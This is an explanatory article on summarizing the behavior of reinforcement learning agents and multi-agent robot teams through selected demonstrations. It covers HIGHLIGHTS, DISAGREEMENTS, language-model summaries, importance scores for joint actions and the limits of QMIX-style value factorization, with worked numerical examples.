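# Summarizing the behavior of multi-agent teams with selected demonstrations

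## What a policy summary is, and what changes with a team

A policy summary is a short account, for human readers, of how a trained agent or team of agents behaves across many situations. The agents learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and what they learn is usually stored in a neural network that is very hard for people to interpret. A team also passes through far more situations than anyone can watch. Most are routine, and the rare ones that matter may never come up while someone is watching. Researchers therefore select a few informative moments, or reduce the behavior to a small graph or a chart of which agent does what and in what order. They developed the idea for single agents in the late 2010s and extended it to teams a few years later, so far mostly in small cooperative games and grid worlds (maps of square cells on which simulated robots move step by step).

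### Reinforcement learning with one robot and with three

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent is in a state, which is everything relevant about the situation at that moment. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule to increase the total reward. A trajectory is a recorded run of states, actions and rewards.

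Nearly everything that follows also depends on the Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a). This is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, usually with distant rewards counting for a little less than near ones. Suppose a rescue robot stands beside a sagging wall, and its Q-values are 8 for backing away and −20 for pushing ahead. In an empty corridor, the same two actions might have Q-values of 8 and 7.5, so the choice between them would matter much less there.

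In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), a drone and two ground vehicles have to rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire in a building. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle together, and clearing the obstacle takes both ground vehicles. Any one robot can put out the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

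The joint state of this team combines the states of all three robots. A joint action is one action for each robot at the same step, such as the drone lifting, the first vehicle lifting, and the second driving north. A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action in every joint state.

One controller can apply that joint policy, or each robot can apply its own part. Under centralized execution, one controller sees everything and directs all the robots. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) describes this as treating the team as a single big agent, and points out that it needs fast and perfect communication, which is often unavailable in real settings. Under decentralized execution, each robot acts on its own observations. If every robot could see the full joint state, the difference would be slight, because each could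 look up the one joint action the policy assigns to that state and perform its own part, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes. The difference is large when each robot sees only a small area. In the search-and-rescue world that Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) use in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a robot sees one cell in each direction, so a ground vehicle may not know that the drone has already found the victim. Developers often train such robots with shared information and then let each act alone, so "centralized" alone can be ambiguous between training and execution.

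### The idea of summarizing a strategy

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed the general framework in a short position paper, *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), and expanded it in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019). They observe that an agent has too many states for anyone to list what it does in each one, and that people form incomplete and unstable ideas of how a machine behaves. They therefore propose showing the agent's behavior in a small number of carefully selected states.

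A policy summary differs from an explanation of a decision already made. In a medical example, an explanation would usually give the reasons a system prescribed a particular drug to one patient. A summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the system would choose for each, before anyone relies on the system. People can use the summary to choose between rival systems, work alongside one, or decide how much autonomy to grant it.

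In its simplest form, the problem is to take a simulator in which the agent can run, choose a set T of k pairs, each made of a state and the action the agent takes there, and show T to the user. Amir and colleagues divide the work into deciding which states to extract, how to represent them, and what interface to present them through.

Extraction methods choose states by several criteria, which can conflict. One is importance, and the best-known method that uses it, HIGHLIGHTS, ranks states by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. Importance alone can give a repetitive summary, in which a search robot dodges one collapse after another. A second criterion is coverage, so that the user also sees the robot in poor visibility, near a fire, or with victims scattered over the site. A third is how often a state comes up in practice. A user choosing between two agents needs to see the states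 in which they act differently. *I Don't Think So* (2021) builds summaries from such states, because two agents of very different ability may behave alike in the states that both rate as most important.

Another approach is to select the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the whole policy, instead of using these rules of thumb. A third is to have people program their own agents for the task and see which situations the programmers choose to distinguish.

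Representation means turning the data an agent computes with into something a person can understand. A summary might reduce a rescue robot's raw sensor readings to a map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. For the interface, short video clips suit a physical robot, while a program that gives investment advice may need text or plots of the market. In either case, users should be able to ask for more states of a certain kind.

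The right way to evaluate a policy summary depends on its purpose. Researchers can test whether people predict the agent's next action, pick the better of two agents, or work more smoothly with an agent, and they can measure how much effort the summary takes. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judged the updated policy from demonstrations.

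All of this concerns one agent. Amir and colleagues close by naming summaries of agent teams among the problems still open.

### Selecting moments or compressing behavior

HIGHLIGHTS and related methods show the user selected demonstrations, which are clips of behavior that occurred in a recording or simulation, with the setting intact. Each clip is accurate, but the viewer has to guess from a handful of them what happens everywhere else.

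Other methods compress many trajectories into a graph, a chart or a few sentences, often using predicates, which are yes-or-no features of a state such as "the victim has been rescued". All the detailed states that agree on every predicate count as one abstract state, and a policy graph links abstract states by the actions observed between them, with their frequencies. The reader can quickly see the overall pattern of behavior, but not the details the predicates leave out, which may include the reason a robot failed.

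*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) also separates policy summaries, such as clips and critical states, from surrogate models, which approximate an opaque policy with something readable, such as a graph or a decision tree. Both categories include many methods for single agents but few for teams. The survey covers work up to 2024, and two of its nine surrogate graphs and one of its seventeen surrogate decision trees deal with several agents.

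Most methods for teams compress a team's behavior. Boggess and colleagues, for example, reduce the rescue team's behavior to a chart of its most likely sequence of completed tasks. One reason is probably that users tend to ask who does what with whom, which a chart shows directly and a clip shows only for one occasion. Another is that the single-agent method for choosing clips has problems when several agents act at once.

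### What a team changes

The most obvious problem with a team is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with its size. If each agent has the same number of actions, the number of joint actions is that number raised to the power of the team's size. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh use the example of three robots with six actions each, which gives 6³ = 216 joint actions. Nine agents with five actions each have 5⁹ = 1,953,125 joint actions in every state. The number of joint states grows in the same way. A score that compares the best action with the worst is easy to compute over five options, but enumerating nearly two million is impractical. The team has also never tried most of those joint actions, so any learned Q-values for them are guesses.

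A moment can also matter only because of a combination of actions. For example, when the drone and a ground vehicle are beside the victim, the rescue might be worth 10 if both lift now and 0 otherwise. While the vehicle waits, the drone's choice makes no difference, because lifting and waiting both yield 0. The same holds for the vehicle while the drone waits. A method that examines each robot in turn, with its partner's action fixed on "wait", would therefore skip the most important moment of the mission, although it would flag that moment if the partner's action were fixed on "lift". A score for teams needs some way to detect when the robots' choices matter jointly, without evaluating every joint action.

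A team may have several good ways to do its job. Either ground vehicle can help the drone with the victim, and the mission goes equally well with either one, provided that both vehicles follow the same plan. Game theorists call such arrangements Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists selecting among equilibria as one of the field's standing challenges. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a person and a robot have to pick up one diamond each, but they start with mismatched plans and collide.

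For a summary this has an awkward consequence. Suppose the obstacle is gone, and the two ground vehicles divide the work in one of these ways:

| Share of runs | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | helps with the victim | fights the fire |
| 30% | fights the fire | helps with the victim |
| 30% | waits | helps with the victim |

In an example with invented numbers, the first vehicle's most likely task is the victim, at 40 percent, and the second vehicle's is also the victim, at 60 percent. A reader who sees accurate individual summaries side by side could conclude that both vehicles go to the victim, which never happens. Boggess and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in the side-by-side graphs they used as a baseline.

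### Fidelity and two ways of testing it

Fidelity is how closely a summary matches what the agents do. For a compressed summary, we can check part of this against the record. Boggess and colleagues require a diagram of task orders to be correct, so that no path through it contradicts the order in which an agent did its tasks, and complete, so that each agent's full sequence appears along some path. These conditions are strict, but they only test the diagram against the episode it came from, not whether that episode was typical of the policy.

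With selected moments such a check is empty, since every clip is genuine. What counts there is whether the clips lead to the right conclusions about states that the summary leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, put this into a formula. They look for the set T of k state-action pairs that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

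where π* is the agent's true policy, M is a model of how the reader generalizes from examples, π̂(T, M) is the policy which that model reconstructs from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. In practice they used two measures: the share of unseen states in which the reconstructed policy picks the right action, and the difference in total reward between the two policies.

The first usual test of a policy summary is to have a program reconstruct the policy from the summary alone and measure how accurate the copy is. The result depends heavily on the program. Lage and colleagues tried imitation learning, which predicts the action from similar states in the summary, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the agent's goals and then plans accordingly. In a grid world of 81 cells, the inverse reinforcement learner correctly predicted 91 percent of the unseen actions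 from a 24-state summary made for it, while the imitation learner predicted 24 percent from the same summary.

For the second test, the same researchers showed summaries to 147 participants recruited online and asked each to predict the agent's action in nine new states. In a simulator of HIV treatment, participants who saw the summary made for imitation got 45 percent right, against 33 percent for the other summary and 25 percent for guessing. Most of them (78 percent) described reasoning by similarity, which fits the result. In the grid world, the choice of summary made no difference (38 and 37 percent, against 20 for guessing). Matched programs scored between 67 and 100 percent on the same questions, so a good score on the first test is weak evidence about people. Participants brought in their own ideas. Some decided that the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, although they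 had been told in the instructions that it responded only to tile color.

Both tests get harder with a team. If someone predicts each of three robots' actions correctly 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, they will predict all three correctly only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Averaging accuracy over the robots would hide this. Researchers studying teams have tended to ask participants about coordination instead. For example, Boggess and colleagues asked whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

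## HIGHLIGHTS: picking the moments that matter for one agent

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm makes a video summary of a trained agent. It runs the agent in simulation, scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there, and keeps short clips around the highest-scoring states. Amir and Amir (2018) compare the result to the videos that scouting agencies make of a player's best moments, except that the agent's summary should also include its failures.

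The score is the state's importance, the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For the rescue robot, importance is 8 − (−20) = 28 beside the sagging wall and 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 in the empty corridor. Researchers had already used this difference to decide when a teacher program should advise a learning agent.

### Building the summary

The user sets the number of clips (k), the length of each clip (l states), the number of simulated runs, how many states to show after the important one, and a minimum interval between clips. Amir and Amir used 5 clips of 40 states, 50 runs, 10 states after and an interval of 50. With those settings, the program does the following at each step:

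1. The agent acts, and the program adds the state and the action to a buffer that holds only the latest 40.
2. The program computes I(s) from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program starts a new one for s. If it already has five, the program starts a new one only when I(s) is higher than the lowest importance in the summary, and it deletes the clip with that lowest score.
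4. Ten steps later, the program copies the buffer into the new clip, which therefore shows 29 states before s, s itself, and ten states after it.
5. The program considers no other state for the summary until 50 steps after s, so that clips do not overlap.

The five clips left after the last run are the summary. Clips are more useful than single states because watching a self-driving car for one second, for example, shows very little about how it drives.

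The program never has to store a full run, so it needs little memory, and it could even work while the agent is still training. The drawback of the last step is that if a mildly important state enters the summary and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the program skips the second, and the clip ends before reaching it. Ranking all the states of a finished recording would avoid this. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm is easy to adapt to recordings.

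The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes the replacement rule to avoid a repetitive summary. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state's clip if the new state is more important. This requires a measure of distance between states, such as Euclidean distance when each state is a list of numbers.

In this example with invented numbers, the rescue robot passes through four states, and the summary has room for two clips. The states are far enough apart that the interval doesn't matter. Two sensor readings, wall strain and heat, describe each state.

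| Situation, in order | Strain, heat | Q: back away | Q: wait | Q: push ahead | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagging wall | 9, 1 | 8 | 2 | −20 | 28 |
| Empty corridor | 1, 1 | 8 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Second sagging wall | 8, 1 | 8 | 1 | −22 | 30 |
| Burning doorway | 2, 8 | 6 | 3 | −10 | 16 |

HIGHLIGHTS starts with the first wall and the corridor. It replaces the corridor, which has an importance of 0.5, with the second wall, which has an importance of 30. It rejects the doorway because its importance of 16 is less than the first wall's 28. The user sees the robot back away from a sagging wall twice.

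HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the second wall with the first, because the first is much closer to it than the corridor is, and keeps the second because its importance is 30 and the first's is 28. The doorway is closer to the corridor (a distance of about 7.1) than to the second wall (about 9.2), and its importance of 16 is higher than the corridor's 0.5, so the doorway replaces the corridor. The user now sees one wall and one fire. If the robot had never met a fire, the corridor would have stayed in the summary, because no similar state with higher importance would have replaced it.

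### The original study and its successors

Amir and Amir tested both versions on Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player steers through a maze and eats pellets worth 10 points each while ghosts give chase. A power pellet is worth 50 points and briefly lets the player eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They wanted to know whether people could tell which of two agents was better from summaries that did not show the score.

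The HIGHLIGHTS paper compares its method with two simple baselines. "First" showed the first five clips of play, as if someone had watched until they ran out of time. "Random" showed five clips drawn at random, so common situations were more likely to appear.

In the first experiment, 40 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw all three kinds of summary. For each of the nine combinations of agent pair and summary method, they chose which agent they would like to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice.

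Participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 12.09 times the odds with First and 2.38 times the odds with Random. If half the choices made with a baseline were correct, these ratios would correspond to about 92 and 70 percent correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over First held for all three pairs of agents. The advantage over Random was significant only for the pair of 400-game and 2,000-game agents, probably because the 200-game and 2,000-game agents are easy to tell apart with any clips, and the 200-game and 400-game agents are hard to tell apart with any. First sometimes misled participants because the best agent took more risks early in the game, and some participants concluded that it would soon lose.

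Participants also rated which of two summaries of the same agent was more helpful, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 favored HIGHLIGHTS. The median was 6 against First and 5 against Random, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. That agent could lure ghosts and then eat them, so there was more to show in its highlights. Amir and Amir also suggest that the weaker agents' Q-values may have been less accurate, which would make the choice of clips worse for the agents whose weaknesses people most need to see.

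The second experiment, with 48 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with HIGHLIGHTS and Random. Diversity helped with the hardest comparison, between the 200-game and 400-game agents (odds ratio 4.2), but made no significant difference for the other two comparisons. Participants often mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one clip, or that the stronger one ate ghosts. HIGHLIGHTS did worse on this pair than in the first experiment, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's advantage remained significant after the researchers pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data from both experiments. Against Random, the odds ratios were 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

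In the second experiment, participants were clearly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people find a short summary sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

The 2018 agents computed Q-values from seven hand-made features. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural networks that learned from screen pixels. One agent learned from the normal score, one only from eating power pellets, and one from the normal score with an extra penalty for being caught. In a study with 133 participants, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent, and at picking the better agent, than people who saw randomly sampled clips. Adding saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influenced a decision,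 made no significant difference, and most participants did not mention using them.

The evidence for HIGHLIGHTS is weaker outside Pac-Man. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people which rewards an agent prioritized. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than randomly sampled ones in Pac-Man (159 participants), but not in a highway driving simulator (127 participants). In both, participants did better with bar charts that split the agent's Q-values by type of reward, such as speed and lane position. Septon and colleagues suggest that behavior on the highway varies too little for the choice of clips to matter much.

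### Which actions to compare

The importance score depends on the worst available action, which may be one that no sensible agent would consider. Suppose the rescue robot spends the day driving past an open stairwell. Driving on has a Q-value of 8, slowing down has 7.9, and driving over the edge has −30. The importance is 38 every time the robot passes, though the robot has no real decision to make. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem and expect it to be worst where there are many actions, as there are in a team.

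Atari Pac-Man, the version that Huber and colleagues used, makes it concrete. The agent has nine actions, but the game translates the four diagonal moves into ordinary ones, so agents often ignore them and give them low Q-values. Septon and colleagues, following Huber and colleagues, therefore measure importance as the gap between the best and the second-best action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a)

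The stairwell then scores 0.1. However, this version can miss critical moments. If a beam is falling and the robot can dodge left or right equally well, with a Q-value of 8 for each and −20 for staying put, the gap between the two best actions is 0. In practice, the choice of formula depends on the task. Septon and colleagues kept the original for the highway, which has five distinct actions, and used the second-best version for Pac-Man.

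Both formulas also need a list of actions to compare. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out that earlier summary methods all relied on such a list, which does not exist for a robot that steers by continuous angles. The paper instead proposes a measure of the divergence between behaviors.

A wide gap also doesn't always indicate good behavior. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) ranked whole trajectories, collected throughout training, by their average importance per step. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the top five runs by the original formula all ran to the 1,000-step time limit, with an average reward of 117. When the researchers multiplied each gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five were successful landings that averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207.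 Perhaps a craft hovering near the ground has a wide gap at every step because it could crash at any time.

This is not a direct test of HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks single states, and Clifford and colleagues did not test their rankings on people. In a second game, Acrobot, the two rankings barely differed (70.0 against 68.8 steps). They also aimed to find the agent's best runs, but a user deciding whether to trust an agent needs to see its failures too. They add that most of a fully trained agent's runs are almost equally good, so there is little difference to rank them by.

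Other researchers select states by different criteria. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several, including the agent's confidence in a state. A state where the agent is unsure which action to take may reveal a limitation, but it will often score low on both versions of the gap because the Q-values there are usually close together.

### Two good agents, two similar summaries

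Two competent agents that handle the most dangerous moments alike will have almost identical HIGHLIGHTS summaries. If the summaries show different situations, the user cannot tell how one agent would have acted in the situations shown for the other. *I Don't Think So* addresses these problems with the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which builds one summary for both agents.

One agent, the leader, plays while the algorithm checks at every state which action the other agent would choose. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over from that state for a few steps (five in one test, ten in another). The algorithm records where that agent ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Afterwards the two agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

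This usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm has to rank them. Comparing the agents' Q-values at the moment they disagree would be misleading. Both may think the other's action is a mistake, and yet end up in the same place a few steps later, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right. The algorithm therefore compares the states the agents reach after h steps:

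importance = |V(sᴸ₊ₕ) − V(sᴰ₊ₕ)|

Here sᴸ₊ₕ and sᴰ₊ₕ are the states that the leader and the other agent have reached. V(s) is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good state s is, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Importance is high when one agent reaches a state that both rate as good and the other reaches one that both rate as poor. The summary shows the five most important disagreements, leaving out near-duplicates, with both agents on screen at once.

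Amitai and Amir first tested their DISAGREEMENTS algorithm on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The best of their three agents scored 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 55,000 and 50,000. Seventy-four participants saw either DISAGREEMENTS summaries or HIGHLIGHTS summaries that used the second-best version of the gap, and were asked to choose the better agent in each pair. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS struggled, even when one agent scored twice as much as the other. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, which the researchers attribute to a single clip of it hopping between logs. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on all three pairs.

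In the second test, neither agent was better than the other. Forty-five participants watched highway drivers trained with different priorities and judged which of two drivers showed a trait more strongly. For one pair, participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, they did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though the difference was not significant. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

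The results support using disagreements to find the better of two agents, at least in Frogger. They do not show how much of the gain comes from the choice of moments, because DISAGREEMENTS, unlike HIGHLIGHTS, also shows the two agents side by side in the same situation. DISAGREEMENTS also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it compares only two agents at a time.

### Leaving the viewer to find the pattern

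Viewers have to work out what the clips have in common, and one vivid event can dominate their conclusions, as the hopping frog did. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, saw the same thing in a pilot study of a simulated highway driver. If a summary contained a collision, participants tended to match it to any agent that crashed, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. Participants also found a summary of seven full episodes too long.

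One response is to choose demonstrations that make the pattern easier to learn. Menkes and colleagues wanted people to know when to take over from a driver that behaved well in three lanes but only accelerated or braked in the leftmost lane. For each candidate set of five episodes, they trained a program to imitate the driver and scored the set by how well the program predicted the driver's actions elsewhere. In a study with 160 participants, those who saw a high-scoring set were more likely to recognize when they should take over than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). The study did not compare this method with HIGHLIGHTS.

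Another response is to describe the pattern in words. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) does this with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The method runs the agent for 50 episodes, and a rule-based program turns each thing the agent sees and does into a phrase. The model receives this log with a description of the task and summarizes the agent's behavior. Because its answers vary, the researchers generate ten summaries, convert them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and choose the fifth closest to the average, as a compromise between vague and overly specific summaries.

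They tried this on seven agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a door. For an agent that could see only a 3 × 3 area, the text described a "right-wall method", in which the agent goes straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns. Someone watching a few short clips could easily miss this habit.

To check the language model's texts, six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of six of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The texts covered 81 percent of the students' points on average, ranging from 69 to 91 percent, with partial matches counted as half. The students endorsed 82 percent of the points in the texts, counted the same way. They all rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path. These figures measure agreement with people who had watched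 for only two minutes, so they do not directly measure how faithfully the texts describe the policy.

Admoni and colleagues then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people, after excluding 8 of the 200 they recruited. The agents all came from Unlock. One could see everything in front of it, another was the short-sighted agent, and the third acted at random. Participants watched one of the first two agents for two minutes, then rated a text and a set of clips about that agent. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5 percent said it was better for understanding the agent's behavior.

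In the second task, each participant received either texts or clips and had to pick, from three 20-second videos, the agent that matched each summary. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Readers of the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent but not significantly more accurate, a mismatch similar to the one Amir and Amir found in 2018. People clearly preferred the text, but there is no evidence that it helped them recognize an agent better than the clips did.

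These summaries may also have been at a disadvantage, because many short clips are probably harder to follow than a few long ones. The researchers used 20 highlights with a context length of 5, while the 2018 study used five clips of 40 states.

Several participants liked the text because it explained why the agent did something. Those explanations call for caution, because the language model had only a log of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received, so any motive in the text is a guess. The method also needs a program that can describe each situation in words. This is easy in a grid world, where the exact state is available, but harder with camera images, for which the researchers suggest object detection or vision-language models. They also propose attaching clips to each pattern the text describes, so that readers could check the claims against what the agent did.

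*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a clustering algorithm that finds the pattern by counting. It describes each state by predicates and groups similar states. Within each group, it keeps the most frequent combinations of predicates until they cover a set share of the states, then reports only the predicates that have the same value in all of those combinations. For the rescue robot, it might describe one group as "near a fire, victim not yet rescued". Unlike a language model, this method cannot invent a pattern, but it can only use predicates that someone defined beforehand. The cutoff also removes the rarest combinations, which may include the dangerous moments that HIGHLIGHTS selects.

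## Scoring a moment when several agents act at once

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the gap between one agent's best and worst Q-values. With two robots, the Q-value depends on what both of them do. A score could compare the best and worst joint actions, or one robot's best and worst actions while the other robot's action stays fixed. It could also measure how much the effect of one robot's action depends on the other's. Each version selects different moments.

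### Three situations for two robots

In this example with invented numbers, two robots each choose between acting and waiting. A heavy box takes both robots to lift, and a robot that strains at it alone does some damage. Either robot can put out a small fire. Only robot 1 can open a locked door, and it makes no difference what robot 2 does there. The Q-values are:

| Situation | Both act | Only robot 1 acts | Only robot 2 acts | Both wait |
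|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 10 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Fire | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Door | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Joint importance applies the HIGHLIGHTS formula to the team, with the maximum and minimum running over all joint actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a₁, a₂) − min Q(s, a₁, a₂)

Unilateral importance is one robot's own gap while its partner keeps to its best action, which here is to act. The interaction term compares all four joint actions, where a is acting and b is waiting:

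Q(a, a) − Q(a, b) − Q(b, a) + Q(b, b)

The term is what robot 1 gains by acting when robot 2 acts, minus what it gains by acting when robot 2 waits. At the box, robot 1 gains 12 in the first case and loses 2 in the second, so the term is 12 − (−2) = 14.

| Situation | Joint importance | Unilateral importance (robot 1, robot 2) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 12 | 12, 12 | 14 |
| Fire | 10 | 0, 0 | −10 |
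| Door | 10 | 10, 0 | 0 |

Unilateral importance fails to identify the fire as an important moment. While both robots are spraying, either could stop without any loss, so neither robot's choice seems to matter, although the building burns if both stop. The score also depends on which of several good joint actions the team uses. If robot 1 sprays while robot 2 waits, the gaps are 10 and 0, the same as at the door.

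Joint importance flags all three situations but does not distinguish between them. It also adds up unrelated choices. If each robot stands at its own locked door and each door is worth 10, the joint gap is 20, so that moment would outrank the box even though the robots are not working together.

Some researchers score a moment for a single agent by the gap between its best and second-best actions, but this method does not carry over to teams. When robot 1 opens the door, robot 2 can either act or wait, and these two joint actions tie for best, so the gap is 0. The gap is 0 whenever any team member has two equally good options, which is probably most of the time in a large team.

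Only the interaction term distinguishes robots that need each other (positive), robots that can replace each other (negative) and robots that act independently (zero). Ranking moments by this term would leave out the door, which still matters. A summary could instead use joint importance to find moments and the interaction term to classify them.

The sign has this meaning only if b stands for not taking part, for both robots. If a is whatever each robot's policy chose, and robot 1 sprays while robot 2 waits, the term for the fire becomes +10. A negative term can also mean conflict. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow passage, where the Q-value is 10 if one goes, −10 if both go and 0 if neither does. The term is −30 because the robots get in each other's way.

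In teams of three or more, the interaction between two agents can depend on what the others do. Suppose a crate is worth 10 if three robots lift it together and 0 otherwise. The interaction term for two of them is 10 if the third lifts and 0 if the third waits. Checking each pair while keeping the other agents' actions as they were would therefore detect the interaction when the team lifted the crate, but miss it when all three waited.

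No published method appears to run HIGHLIGHTS with any of these scores. Boggess and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no existing method summarized the policies of decentralized teams. Their earlier summary follows the team's most probable path, regardless of how much each moment on it matters.

The closest related work is *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which uses similar scores to choose training examples for human-readable decision trees that imitate a team's neural networks. In the simpler of its two methods, IVIPER, an agent's score is the gap between its policy's value and the Q-value of its worst action while the other agents follow their policies. This is essentially unilateral importance. The other method, also called MAVIPER, averages the gap over the actions the other agents could take. In the example, if the partner's two actions count equally, each robot scores 6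 at the box and 5 at the fire, while at the door one robot scores 10 and the other 0. Averaging therefore picks up the fire, but scores it almost the same as the box.

Milani and colleagues tested the trees in three simple simulated worlds. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an intruder cannot tell which is the real one. Trees trained with MAVIPER's score coordinated better there than trees trained the same way with IVIPER's. This suggests that averaging over partners' actions helps find states where coordination matters, but the researchers did not show those states to people.

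### The cost of joint Q-values

Computing joint importance requires a Q-value for every joint action. A network that estimates these values directly becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2020).

A common solution is to build the team's Q-value from separate values for each agent's own actions. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add these values. QMIX (Rashid et al.) combines them with a neural network constrained to be monotonic, meaning the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises.

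The restriction makes the best joint action easy to find, because it consists of each agent's own best action, and the same holds for the worst. For nine robots with five actions each, computing the joint gap requires 45 individual values and two runs of the combining network.

However, a monotonic function cannot represent the box example, because it must rank each robot's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. If it ranks lifting above waiting, it cannot score lifting alone (−2) below both robots waiting (0). If it ranks waiting above lifting, it cannot score lifting together highest. *QMIX* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, states more generally that the method cannot perfectly represent a value function in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

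A monotonic function can represent the team's values at the fire, but a sum cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the sum as too restrictive for many coordination tasks. If the team's value is a sum, the four values in the interaction term always cancel, so the term is 0 everywhere. In this example, an additive function fitted to all four joint actions with equal weight would also give a joint gap of exactly 10 at the box, the fire and the door, so these scores would not distinguish the three situations.

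Two payoff tables from Rashid and colleagues differ in only one entry, but QMIX can represent just one of them. In the first table, two agents each choose A or B, and they receive 8 if both choose B, 1 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose A. QMIX can represent this table, but VDN cannot. The second table raises the payoff for both choosing A from 0 to 2, and neither method can represent it.

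How much this distorts a summary depends on what the team did in training. If every joint action at the box counts equally, the monotonic function with the smallest squared error gives 10 for lifting together and about −1.3 for everything else. The gap is 11.3, close to the true 12. But if each robot independently tried lifting only 2 percent of the time, the closest monotonic function ranks waiting above lifting for both robots, and the gap falls to about 1.9. The box would be least likely to appear in the summary of a team that never learned to lift it, even though that team's users most need to see it.

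*MAVEN* (2019) points out that QMIX can learn a good policy even when it cannot represent the true values. Importance scores used to build a summary can still be inaccurate, because they also depend on the values of the actions the team did not take.

Rashid and colleagues review methods that fall between one value per agent and one per joint action by adding a term for each pair of agents. Nine robots have 36 pairs, and each pair has 25 joint actions, so 900 values would cover every pair. A pair's interaction term could come directly from its table, but pairwise terms would still not capture the crate that needs three robots. Castellini, Oliehoek and Savani tested how well several such approaches represent one-shot games, in which each agent acts once. They identified sparse values and very tight coordination requirements as reasons for poor performance. A box that is worth something only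 when everyone lifts has both properties.

Another option is to estimate the score from a sample of actions. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) score a state by the variance of its Q-values over an agent's actions, instead of the difference between the highest and lowest. In a maze with a row of cliffs, the highest score was at the only gap between them. For a simulated walking robot with continuous movements, they estimated the variance from 1,000 random actions.

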